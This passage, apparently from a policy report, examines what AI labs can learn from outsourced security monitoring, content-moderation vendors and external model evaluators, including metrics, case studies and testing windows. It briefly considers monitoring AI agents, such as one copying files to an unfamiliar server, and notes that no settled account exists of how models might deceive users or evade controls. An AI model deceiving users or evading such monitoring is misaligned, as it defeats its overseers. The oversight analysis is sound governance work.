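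The NCSC's David S is more direct about the drawbacks of an outside SOC, whose analysts can lack knowledge of, say, a project's architecture and may respond to alerts less promptly than an internal team. For services built from a cloud provider's ready-made components, David S thinks the engineers who run the service are likely to spot suspicious behaviour better than a general SOC analyst. This applies even if the analyst is an employee, since the useful knowledge comes from working on the system every day.

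David S also warns about written requirements, using the example of GPG13, a monitoring guide published by the NCSC's predecessor. Officials began to require compliance with it before a government service could go live. Suppliers advertised their products as compliant, and monitoring sometimes became a box-ticking exercise. As services grew more varied, their owners had no incentive to look for risks that the guide did not mention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay predicts similar neglect under any contract that rewards only the part of a job the buyer can measure.

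Commercial advice broadly agrees that context matters, though the seller's interest has to be kept in mind. Rapid7 (2024), a security company, quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that in-house staff are often best for strategic roles, including senior investigator, incident response manager and red team tester, because people in these roles need to understand the business. The advice on red team testers conflicts with what many firms do, since 42% of the 2025 respondents left red-teaming wholly to outsiders. Testers who understand the business can choose the targets that matter most, but outsiders are more likely to try something the defenders never thought of, so a firm that can afford both has good reason to use both.

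Providers can learn about a client's business. Arctic Wolf, a provider that quotes the NCSC's advice on understanding an organisation's critical assets, gives each client a named team. But the client has to keep such a team up to date. Splunk's *SOC Models*, an account of a 2023 discussion among security managers, reports that some found keeping a provider informed took about as much work as doing the job themselves. A few managers at an industry event are weak evidence, but a comparison of contract price with salaries would leave out the work they describe.

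### Knowing one's own network

*I Know My Network*, a 2004 study by John Goodall, Wayne Lutters and Anita Komlodi, drew on interviews with analysts who looked for intrusions. It found that they relied on two kinds of expertise. They gained general knowledge of networks and attacks from training and from a wide community of analysts who freely shared news of the latest threats. Knowing what was normal on their own network took long experience with it, and outsiders could do little to supply that knowledge.

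Suppose a server starts sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address abroad at three in the morning. An outside analyst would see this as a sign of theft. An analyst at the company may know that the finance department has hired a new backup service and that backups run at night. The company's analyst might also know that this server should never send anything abroad, and raise the alarm over a transfer small enough for an outsider to ignore.

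Most security alerts turn out to have a harmless explanation. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", events that correctly match a detection rule but have a legitimate explanation within the organisation. Better detection software does not remove these alarms unless someone also tells it about the legitimate activity, such as a new backup service.

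This limits how much work a provider can take off its client. If a provider receives 1,000 alerts and can dismiss 800 from general knowledge, the other 200 still need someone who knows the network. If two of those 200 are real attacks, the client's staff will see 100 alerts for every attack. They may start to ignore the provider's messages, especially if the provider escalates anything doubtful for fear of blame.

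However, employees don't automatically have this knowledge. When Faris Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* in 2019, a common complaint was that they could not see all the devices on their own networks or how these were connected. The 2026 SANS survey separately asked 69 senior security executives for the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, and 24% chose a lack of visibility across the organisation, more than chose any other answer. If a provider insists on a complete inventory of machines before it starts work, such a firm might learn more about its own network.

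All three field studies are based on small numbers of interviews, and interviewees may overrate knowledge that makes them hard to replace. None of the studies compared how insiders and outsiders handled the same alerts. They explain why an outsider would find triage difficult, but they don't measure how many more attacks an outsider would miss.

### Claims data on managed detection

Insurance claims should be better evidence, because they show how much a failure cost. Managed detection and response (MDR) is a service in which an outside team watches a client's computers and takes agreed actions against intruders. In 2025 Sophos, which sells MDR, published an analysis of 282 cyber insurance claims. The average claim was about $75,000 among organisations with MDR and about $3 million among those with only protective software.

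A fortyfold difference is too large to credit to the service alone. The comparison has a selection problem, because firms chose whether to buy MDR. Those that did may also keep better backups, install updates sooner and employ more security staff, all of which would reduce their losses anyway.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in breach losses between firms with and without managed detection and response (MDR). In a hypothetical case where MDR has no effect, a breach costs a careful firm $100,000 and a careless one $2 million. If 90% of the firms with MDR are careful, their average loss is $290,000. If only 30% of the firms without it are careful, their average is $1.43 million, almost five times as much.

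Another weakness of claims data is that it includes only firms that made a claim. If MDR catches many intrusions early and clients claim a few thousand dollars for each investigation, the average claim would fall even if the service never prevented a disaster. With 282 claims, a few very large ones could also account for much of the difference between the averages.

An insurer could make a more careful comparison by following the same firms before and after they bought MDR, or by comparing firms just above and just below the size at which the insurer starts to require it. But even a perfect version of the Sophos comparison would show only that having people watch the alerts is better than relying on software alone. It would not help a firm choose between an outside team and an equally well-funded team of its own, which is the choice an AI lab faces.

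### Target: alerts that went nowhere

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on as many as 70 million people. Staff of the US Senate's Commerce Committee reconstructed the theft in a 2014 report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, drawing heavily on press accounts. The thieves entered Target's network with login details they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then installed malware on the tills.

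Target had recently bought detection software from the security company FireEye, and a team of specialists in Bangalore watched it around the clock. On 30 November the thieves installed malware for sending out the card data, and the software raised an alert. The team in Bangalore told Target's security operations center in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. More alerts followed on 2 December. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not enabled that feature. Target discovered the breach only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

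Target later said that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. That judgement was disastrous, but large companies receive so many alerts that such a mistake is harder to avoid than it looks in hindsight. Target's reluctance to let new software delete files automatically was also understandable, because a false alarm could have disabled tills during the busiest shopping weeks of the year.

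Press accounts describe the Bangalore specialists as Target's own team, so the case is poor evidence against vendors, although people often cite it as a failure of outsourced monitoring. The specialists detected the malware and passed the warning on. The breach continued because they could not act themselves and the people who could act did not see the urgency. An AI lab could have the same problem with only its own employees. If it hires a vendor to watch its models at night, it must also decide who will answer the vendor's call and what the vendor may do if nobody answers.

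### Okta: waiting for a supplier's report

Okta runs login systems for thousands of other companies. In January 2022 some of its customer support staff worked for an outside firm, Sitel. According to Okta's published timeline, its security team received an alert on 20 January that someone had tried to add a new way of logging in to a Sitel support engineer's Okta account. Okta suspended the account within hours and told Sitel what it had seen. Sitel hired a forensic firm to investigate.

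The forensic firm finished its investigation at the end of February and dated its report 10 March. Sitel sent Okta a summary on 17 March. On 22 March, two months after the first alert, the hacking group Lapsus$ published screenshots taken from inside Okta's support tools, which is how Okta's customers learned of the intrusion. Sitel gave Okta the full report later that day.

Okta first announced that the breach might have affected as many as 366 customers, the number whose accounts Sitel's staff had accessed in the relevant five days. Its final investigation found that the intruder controlled one engineer's workstation for 25 minutes and looked at the accounts of two customers. The intrusion was minor, and much of the harm came from the delay, because for weeks Okta could not tell its customers whether they were safe.

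Okta's chief security officer criticised how long Sitel had taken, but admitted that Okta should have moved faster once it had the summary. Okta accepted ultimate responsibility for its supplier. In January it had believed it had stopped an attempt to take over a single account, and had not recognised a risk to its customers. The evidence that would have corrected this belief was on Sitel's machines, and Sitel, which had its own reputation to protect, controlled the investigation.

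Okta stopped using Sitel and said that it would directly manage every device that contractors used to reach its support tools. Managing the devices deals with the cause of the delay, because a client that holds the logs can start investigating at once, even if its supplier does not cooperate. An AI lab whose models run on a testing vendor's machines would need the same access, or at least a contract that requires the vendor to hand over raw logs within hours rather than a finished report after weeks.

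### Clorox: the help desk

In July 2025 the cleaning products company Clorox sued the outsourcing firm Cognizant in a California court over a cyberattack that had disrupted its production. Cognizant ran the help desk that Clorox's employees called when they had lost their passwords. According to the complaint, a criminal called the desk in August 2023 pretending to be an employee, and the agents gave out new login details without checking who was calling. Clorox says that its procedures required such a check, and it put its losses at about $380 million.

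Clorox also alleges that Cognizant hampered the recovery by failing to deactivate certain accounts and to restore data properly. Cognizant replied publicly that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the scale of the damage on Clorox's inadequate defences.

Clorox and its vendor could both be partly right. If the allegations are true, the vendor's agents broke a simple rule. But if one stolen password can stop a company's production, the company has other weaknesses, and Clorox was responsible for fixing its own. Economists call this double moral hazard. The complaint contains one party's allegations and the press statement contains the other's defence, so these documents aren't enough to determine how much each party contributed.

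The help desk also shows how a firm can misjudge the risk of outsourcing a task. Its agents could let anyone into the network by resetting a password, though the work looks clerical and far less sensitive than red-teaming or forensics. Firms and AI labs should consider what an outsider could do with the access a job requires, as well as how much skill the job takes. A contractor who only runs tests on an unreleased model may hold credentials that a thief would value more than the test results.

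Compliance with the rule on identity checks would have been cheap to verify, unlike the quality of a threat hunt. Clorox could have paid people to call the service desk and ask for a password without proving who they were. If agents skip the check on one call in ten, 30 test calls have about a 96% chance of catching them at least once. For monitoring systems, David S similarly recommends planting a harmless marker in a service's activity and raising an alarm if it doesn't appear in the logs in time. A client can also stage imitation attacks without warning its provider. This partly solves the problem of interpreting a quiet month, since the client knows how many of its own attacks the provider should have reported. These tests don't show how the provider would handle an attack that the client has not imagined.

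### How far AI labs resemble these firms

Like other companies, an AI lab has a network to defend, including laptops, passwords and a help desk. Thieves want its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The evidence from computer security applies directly to defending this network.

The evidence from outsourced computer security applies to the monitoring of AI models, but with reservations. A vendor's analyst who sees an AI agent copying files to a new server may not know whether an engineer asked for it, just as an outside security analyst may not recognise a nightly backup. Only someone who knows the project can tell. Many firms have outsiders do the first triage and insiders judge the doubtful cases, and this could work at a lab too. The lab would need someone on its side who treats escalated alerts as urgent, which Target lacked, and who has permission to stop the agent.

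Labs also have an advantage over a typical client such as Clorox, a bleach maker that had no particular reason to be expert in computer security. A lab employs many of the people who best understand its models, so it should be far better at specifying safety work and judging what the vendor delivers. However, those people may not have time to supervise a vendor in the weeks before a release.

The comparison between outsourced computer security and AI safety assurance is weakest on the knowledge the provider brings. Security specialists have had decades to learn how attackers behave. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' known methods that defenders use worldwide, so a provider and a new client can quickly agree on much of what to look for. AI labs and their vendors have no equally settled account of how a model might deceive its users or evade its controls. They may disagree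 about whether particular behaviour was misconduct, a misunderstood instruction or a software fault. Analysts can't triage alerts consistently until someone settles such questions, and at present the lab mostly has to do that.

A security provider also learns from having many similar clients. Most of them run the same few operating systems and office programs, so an attack on one can teach the provider how to protect the rest. A SOC that serves several organisations can also notice a campaign against all of them when each would see only part of it. This is the best reason to expect an outside provider to outperform an in-house team. An AI safety vendor would have less opportunity to learn this way. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each has its own internal tools, so even a vendor that served them all would have few cases to learn from. The labs are also direct rivals.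 Lessons from a failure at one would be most valuable to the others, and the first lab might well forbid the vendor to share them.

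## Content moderation vendors: what happened when platforms outsourced judgement

Content moderators decide which posts stay on a social media platform. The largest platforms have given most of this work to outside firms, many of which also run call centres and billing departments. The work resembles monitoring AI models because moderators judge what people post against rules that somebody else wrote.

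### Who writes the rules and who applies them

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern business school, concentrates on Facebook. The company at first moderated posts itself, with twelve employees and a single page of rules. By 2010 the team could no longer keep up with user complaints. Facebook turned to vendors to save money and to expand or shrink the workforce more easily.

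Dave Willner, one of the original twelve, led the expansion of the page of rules into a 15,000-word document that people without legal training could apply consistently. By 2020, more than 100 Facebook employees maintained the rules, and about 15,000 people, most of them vendor staff, applied them. The head of the policy team told Barrett that the rules were so detailed because they were meant to leave moderators as little discretion as possible.

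Christopher Gray moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for a vendor called CPL. He could ignore each post, delete it or cover it with a warning, and supervisors expected a decision in 30 to 60 seconds. That meant 600 to 800 posts in a shift. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce quotas.

Detailed rules still fail on cases their writers did not foresee. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from an explosion. The rules banned child nudity, so a moderator who followed them would have deleted it. After a public outcry, Facebook restored the photograph and created an exception for newsworthy content. No vendor had the authority to make those changes. An AI lab that gives a monitoring vendor a list of forbidden behaviour should expect similar cases.

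### How a good score can hide missed violations

Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy. Quality auditors at each site reviewed moderators' decisions and marked the ones they thought were wrong.

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts break the rules. A moderator who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. A diligent moderator who removes 900 of the 1,000 violations, but also removes 2% of the harmless posts by mistake, is right about 97.9% of the time.

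| | Approves everything | Looks for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed, out of 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Harmless posts removed, out of 99,000 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100,000 | 99,000 | 97,920 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.9% |

The first moderator beats a 98% target and the second just misses it, so a vendor whose contract depends on the score has a reason to approve doubtful posts.

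Facebook's moderators mostly saw posts that users or software had already flagged, so violations were presumably much more common than 1%, and it would have been obvious if a vendor was approving everything. Monitoring an AI model is closer to the 1% example, because serious misbehaviour is rare. A lab should ask its vendor what share of violations it catches and what share of harmless activity it wrongly flags. Random spot checks give a poor estimate of the catch rate, because at a 1% violation rate a sample of 500 decisions would contain only about five violations. Adding a hundred known violations to the vendor's queue gives a better estimate, much as staged attacks test a security provider.

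Facebook also estimates prevalence, its term for how often users see content that breaks the rules despite moderation. Prevalence rises when moderators approve everything. A lab could similarly sample from all of its agents' activity, including activity that triggered no alert, but skilled reviewers would have to read a great deal of harmless material to find any problems.

Scores also depend on who marks them. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, believing the baby was dead. The auditor disagreed, counted the deletion as an error and restored the picture. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated for another vendor, Cognizant, in Tampa, estimated that two-thirds of the errors marked against him were removed after he disputed them. If that were typical, a moderator first marked at 95% would end up above 98% after disputing the errors. Gray and a colleague say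 that CPL dismissed them when their scores fell to the mid-90s.

Even a high rate of agreement between moderator and auditor can mean little. If two people each approve a random 99% of posts without reading them, they will agree about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

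Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. A high kappa shows that reviewers interpret the rules in the same way, but they may share the same mistake.

Other evidence suggested that Facebook's accuracy was well below its target. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2018 that moderators were wrong in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that, at three million reviews a day, this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts that readers thought it had handled wrongly, and Facebook admitted mistakes on 22 of them (45%). That percentage is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because the sample contained only suspected mistakes.

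The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of moderators they have for each official EU language and the error rates of their automated moderation. An error rate based on successful appeals, however, mostly counts wrongful removals, since someone whose post breaks the rules has no reason to complain when it stays up.

### Whether outsourcing caused the mistakes

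Barrett wanted the platforms to employ all their moderators directly and double their number. Barrett's case rests largely on interviews. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit its moderation sites and would not say what share of its moderators worked for vendors. Most of the former moderators whom Barrett quotes were suing over their work or considering it, which gave them reason to dwell on what went wrong. Facebook's head of outsourcing, Arun Chandra, replied that such accounts did not match what he had seen on visits, and that many vendor sites were better than Facebook's own offices.

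Valera Zaicev's account comes closest to a comparison of moderation with and without the platform's own staff nearby. Zaicev reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL. He started inside Facebook's Dublin building, where Facebook employees who knew the region could guide him, and his target was 60 to 80 posts a day. CPL then moved him to its own building two miles away and raised the target to 350 posts a day, which cut the time for each from about seven minutes to less than a minute and a half. His new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or its terrorist organisations. He says the quality of decisions fell.

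Zaicev worked for a vendor the whole time, so his experience is weak evidence for ending outsourcing. It better supports giving moderators more time and seating them near people who know the subject, much as British nuclear companies embed some of their contractors. The extra time and the new seating came together, so his account can't show which mattered more.

When the pandemic closed vendors' offices in March 2020, Zuckerberg had full-time employees take over Facebook's most sensitive material, including posts about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism. The company relied more on software for the rest, and the software mistakenly flagged posts by volunteers making masks for doctors and nurses.

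Moderators have sued over the harm the work does to them. In 2020 Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $52 million to settle a California case covering more than 10,000 current and former moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Barrett, the best-known critic of outsourcing, accepts that the material would harm employees too, but criticises vendors for offering yoga and breathing exercises when people needed medical care. In Kenya, reporting on moderators' conditions led to another lawsuit against Facebook and a vote to unionise, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. Barrett discloses in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House* that he filed an affidavit in a Nairobi case at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

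Poor conditions can also lower the quality of the work. Moderators rarely seem to last more than a year or two, so vendors keep losing people who have learned the rules. Vendors may leave too. Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would stop moderating content entirely.

### What vendors made possible

Chandra told Barrett that vendors were useful because they could supply people fluent in dozens of languages, cover nearly every time zone, and move staff quickly when unrest in places such as Hong Kong and Iran set off a wave of reports. The number of Facebook moderators grew from 4,500 in 2016 to 15,000 in 2020. Barrett answers that Facebook could have hired employees around the world instead, and that its 2019 profits of $18.5 billion meant it could afford to.

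A platform could probably have afforded to hire its own moderators, but the need for them changes over time. A surge of posts in one language may last a few weeks, and permanent staff hired for it would then have little to do, whereas a vendor can move moderators from one client to another.

A vendor supplies only the languages its client orders. In 2020, Facebook's moderators understood about 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100.

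### Myanmar, where outsiders knew more

Facebook had ordered far too little moderation from its vendors for Myanmar. UN investigators said in 2018 that the platform had played a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The army and allied Buddhist groups killed as many as 10,000 people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Barrett reports that Facebook had no more than a few Burmese-speaking moderators at the time, all outsourced and based outside Myanmar.

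Facebook paid BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to examine its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on two visits to Myanmar, consultations with about 60 people and interviews with Facebook employees. BSR kept editorial control but did not judge how effectively Facebook carried out its policies. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the result anodyne. BSR's assessment is more useful as a record of what people in Myanmar knew than as an evaluation of Facebook.

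The people BSR interviewed mostly thought that Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. To recognise a threat in Burmese, a moderator has to know the slurs, the history of the conflict and who is allied with whom. Local organisations had this knowledge and had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. One interviewee told BSR, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us". The organisations wanted to help, but they didn't have the staff to do the monitoring themselves or the power to remove anything.

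Facebook's employees understood the rules and the software, but the decisive knowledge lay outside the company, contrary to the assumption critics of outsourcing often make that insiders know best. The employees did have the authority to act, and in August 2018 Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's armed forces. Some interviewees saw advantages in not having staff in Myanmar, because the government could threaten them there. BSR was unsure whether Facebook could have banned the generals if it had employees in the country.

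Warofka (2018) admitted on Facebook's behalf, in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, that the company had not done enough before that year. By August 2018, Facebook had 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing posts and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year. Facebook also reported that it found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user complained, up from 13% two quarters earlier. That is progress in detection, but the percentage excludes hate speech that Facebook never removed.

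An AI lab may likewise lack the knowledge that matters most, such as how people in a particular country would use its model to organise violence. It can buy that knowledge or ask for it, but someone at the lab has to listen, which Facebook took years to do.

### Sama and OpenAI's safety filter

OpenAI used the same kind of vendor to build a safety tool. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT.

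The three contracts were worth about $200,000. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said they earned between $1.46 and $3.74, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and managers. Three workers said their target was 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70.

All four workers told Perrigo that the material had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty. Unless someone checks, a client can easily assume that workers at a vendor on another continent have such protections.

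In one of the documents, a worker asks OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly. The document records no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. Someone may have replied elsewhere, and one query proves little about the project. But a detector trained on such labels repeats the labeller's guess in similar cases, so an unanswered question can do more damage when labelling training data than in ordinary moderation.

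Sama's work for OpenAI ended over a second project. In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. A mistake in this work could be a crime, and both companies agreed that the instructions had gone wrong.

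Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, and OpenAI lost its supplier within weeks. Some workers lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to lower-paid projects. Four employees said managers gave them a different reason for the cancellation: a TIME article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

### AI takes over the vendors' work

Meta, Facebook's parent company, is replacing many of its vendors' moderators with AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. If they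 work well in all of them, vendors will lose one of their main advantages over AI, which can already run around the clock.

Meta said AI was doing half of its content review by June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan narrower than that title suggests, in which AI would do more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year.

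Accounts of the results conflict. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that Meta's moderation AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) includes Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

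Both accounts could be accurate, because moderation can improve on average while getting worse in smaller languages. Suppose that humans make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, and that nine posts in ten are in English. If AI cuts the rate to 8% in English but raises it to 15% in all other languages, the overall rate falls to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes. Speakers of the other languages would see 50% more mistakes. Meta has an interest in the favourable average, while employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have reason to notice failures. Results for each language would help settle the matter.

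Meta trained its review model on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Vendor staff presumably made many of those decisions, working quickly and marked by auditors they distrusted. As the human workforce shrinks, Meta will also have fewer new decisions to check the model against. It still needs people to decide what counts as a mistake, which is a much smaller job than the one it used to outsource but takes more skill.

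An AI lab that is thinking of hiring hundreds of outside reviewers to read its agents' transcripts should expect the same economics. A model can do the first reading more cheaply, which leaves people to judge the doubtful cases and audit the model.

### From posts to transcripts

The record of moderation vendors applies best to labelling and other high-volume work, for which AI labs hire the same kind of firm and sometimes the same firms. It applies much less to specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research, which choose their own methods.

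Monitoring lies between the two. A vendor's staff can check a user's chatbot conversation against written rules, much as they would check a social media post. An agent's transcript, which may cover hours of programming, is harder for outsiders to judge, for the same reasons that a security alert is.

Moderation mistakes get noticed partly because the public sees them. Users complain when their posts are removed, and ProPublica's readers sent in more than 900 examples. The public doesn't see the logs of a lab's internal agents, so a careless monitoring vendor could go undetected for much longer than a careless moderator.

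Neither Barrett nor Meta compared vendor staff with employees on the same posts under the same conditions. Such a comparison would show whether outsourcing itself lowers quality, and a lab could run one for a few days' wages. Before signing a monitoring contract, the lab could give the vendor's reviewers and its own engineers the same 300 transcripts, some with planted violations, and the same time to review each one.

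## Who tests frontier models today: what the published records show

AI labs report their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the evaluator who ran it and to that evaluator's funders.

### Counting the evaluations

The labs did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, slightly more than two per card. The same outsiders evaluate models from different labs, and some take money from labs whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than expected by chance.

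Because there are so few funders, several labs could lose the same tester if one foundation changed its priorities. In a small field, one evaluator can also end up working for competing companies. Epoch AI, a research group, lists its larger paid engagements on its *Support us* page. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data. That same year, Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath. The list is not evidence that Epoch AI favoured either client, and FrontierMath measures mathematical skill rather than danger, but safety evaluators work for the same few companies.

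The 68% covers only the tests labs chose to report, and the labs' share of all testing may be quite different. It could be higher, because labs run internal tests they never publish, or lower, because some outside work goes unrecorded. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them at all. The count also gives an automated quiz that runs in an hour the same weight as several weeks of red-teaming. And if SecureBio writes a virology test and a lab runs it, each has done part of the evaluation.

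System cards also leave out testing that no lab asked for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared the testing for bias, privacy, environmental cost and similar effects in 186 reports that developers released with their models and in 248 outside sources. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Outsiders who study these effects are filling a gap, but no lab has delegated the work to them.

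### What each lab hands over

OpenAI describes its practice in the most detail. Besides the methods review for gpt-oss and the panels of biology experts, it arranges independent evaluations, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess one kind of risk. For GPT-5, these covered long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. OpenAI treats the results as a supplement to the tests its own safety framework requires, so most of this work is a check on OpenAI's assessment rather than delegation.

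OpenAI counts red-teaming separately. Microsoft's AI Red Team brought in more than 70 experts, who spent several weeks attacking successive versions of GPT-5. miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so testers from outside a lab can still have a stake in its success.

Anthropic's recent cards include METR's judgement of how well each model can do AI research. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This was an outside evaluation in the sense that METR reached the conclusion, but Anthropic produced most of the evidence for it.

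The UK's AI Security Institute had also tested Anthropic's models regularly. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute beforehand. This was the first such omission, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after a security incident during testing, which may partly explain the omission. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute had been allowed to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even while access was restricted to selected American organisations.

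Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company would give the institute its next models. The break seems to have been short, at least for Anthropic. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, has a section on the institute's tests. The institute has more technical staff than any other outside tester, but the lab decides whether it sees a given model before release.

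Google DeepMind publishes less about its outside testers. In 2024 it said that those testing Gemini 1.5 Pro could send the model queries for "a number of weeks". Even less is published about Meta and xAI, and neither appears in miclchen's list of published testing periods. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) does name Meta among the labs that increasingly rely on outside evaluators, so a missing testing period may mean only that the company did not publish one. Either way, customers and regulators have much the same difficulty judging how well outsiders have examined a model.

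### How long outsiders get

Most of the periods below come from miclchen's list. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen then spot-checked it. The last period comes from METR.

| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
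| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

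These figures are only roughly comparable because some measure how long the tester had access, others measure how long the tester worked, and some count weekends. For OpenAI's o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. These figures match if OpenAI counted only working days. Many models had outside testers but no published testing period, so the list may not be representative.

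The periods for outside testing are short and haven't grown steadily. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received it four weeks, or 20 business days, before release, but shared its preliminary results on the 17th of those days.

Shortening an access window reduces testing time by a larger proportion than the window itself, because setup takes the same time however long the window is. If a team needs two working days to connect its software and adapt its tests to a new model, it has one day left for testing in a three-day window and eight in a ten-day window.

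Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining was more useful than a hurried assessment would have been, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without Apollo's judgement.

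Earlier access creates another problem, because the lab may still be training the model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK institute first tested and the final version. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before METR published them, and concern a version that its later report calls "Model 3 Early". A lab could give testers several weeks with an early version and then a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. The second round would take little extra work, because the testers' software would already be running.

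### What testers can see

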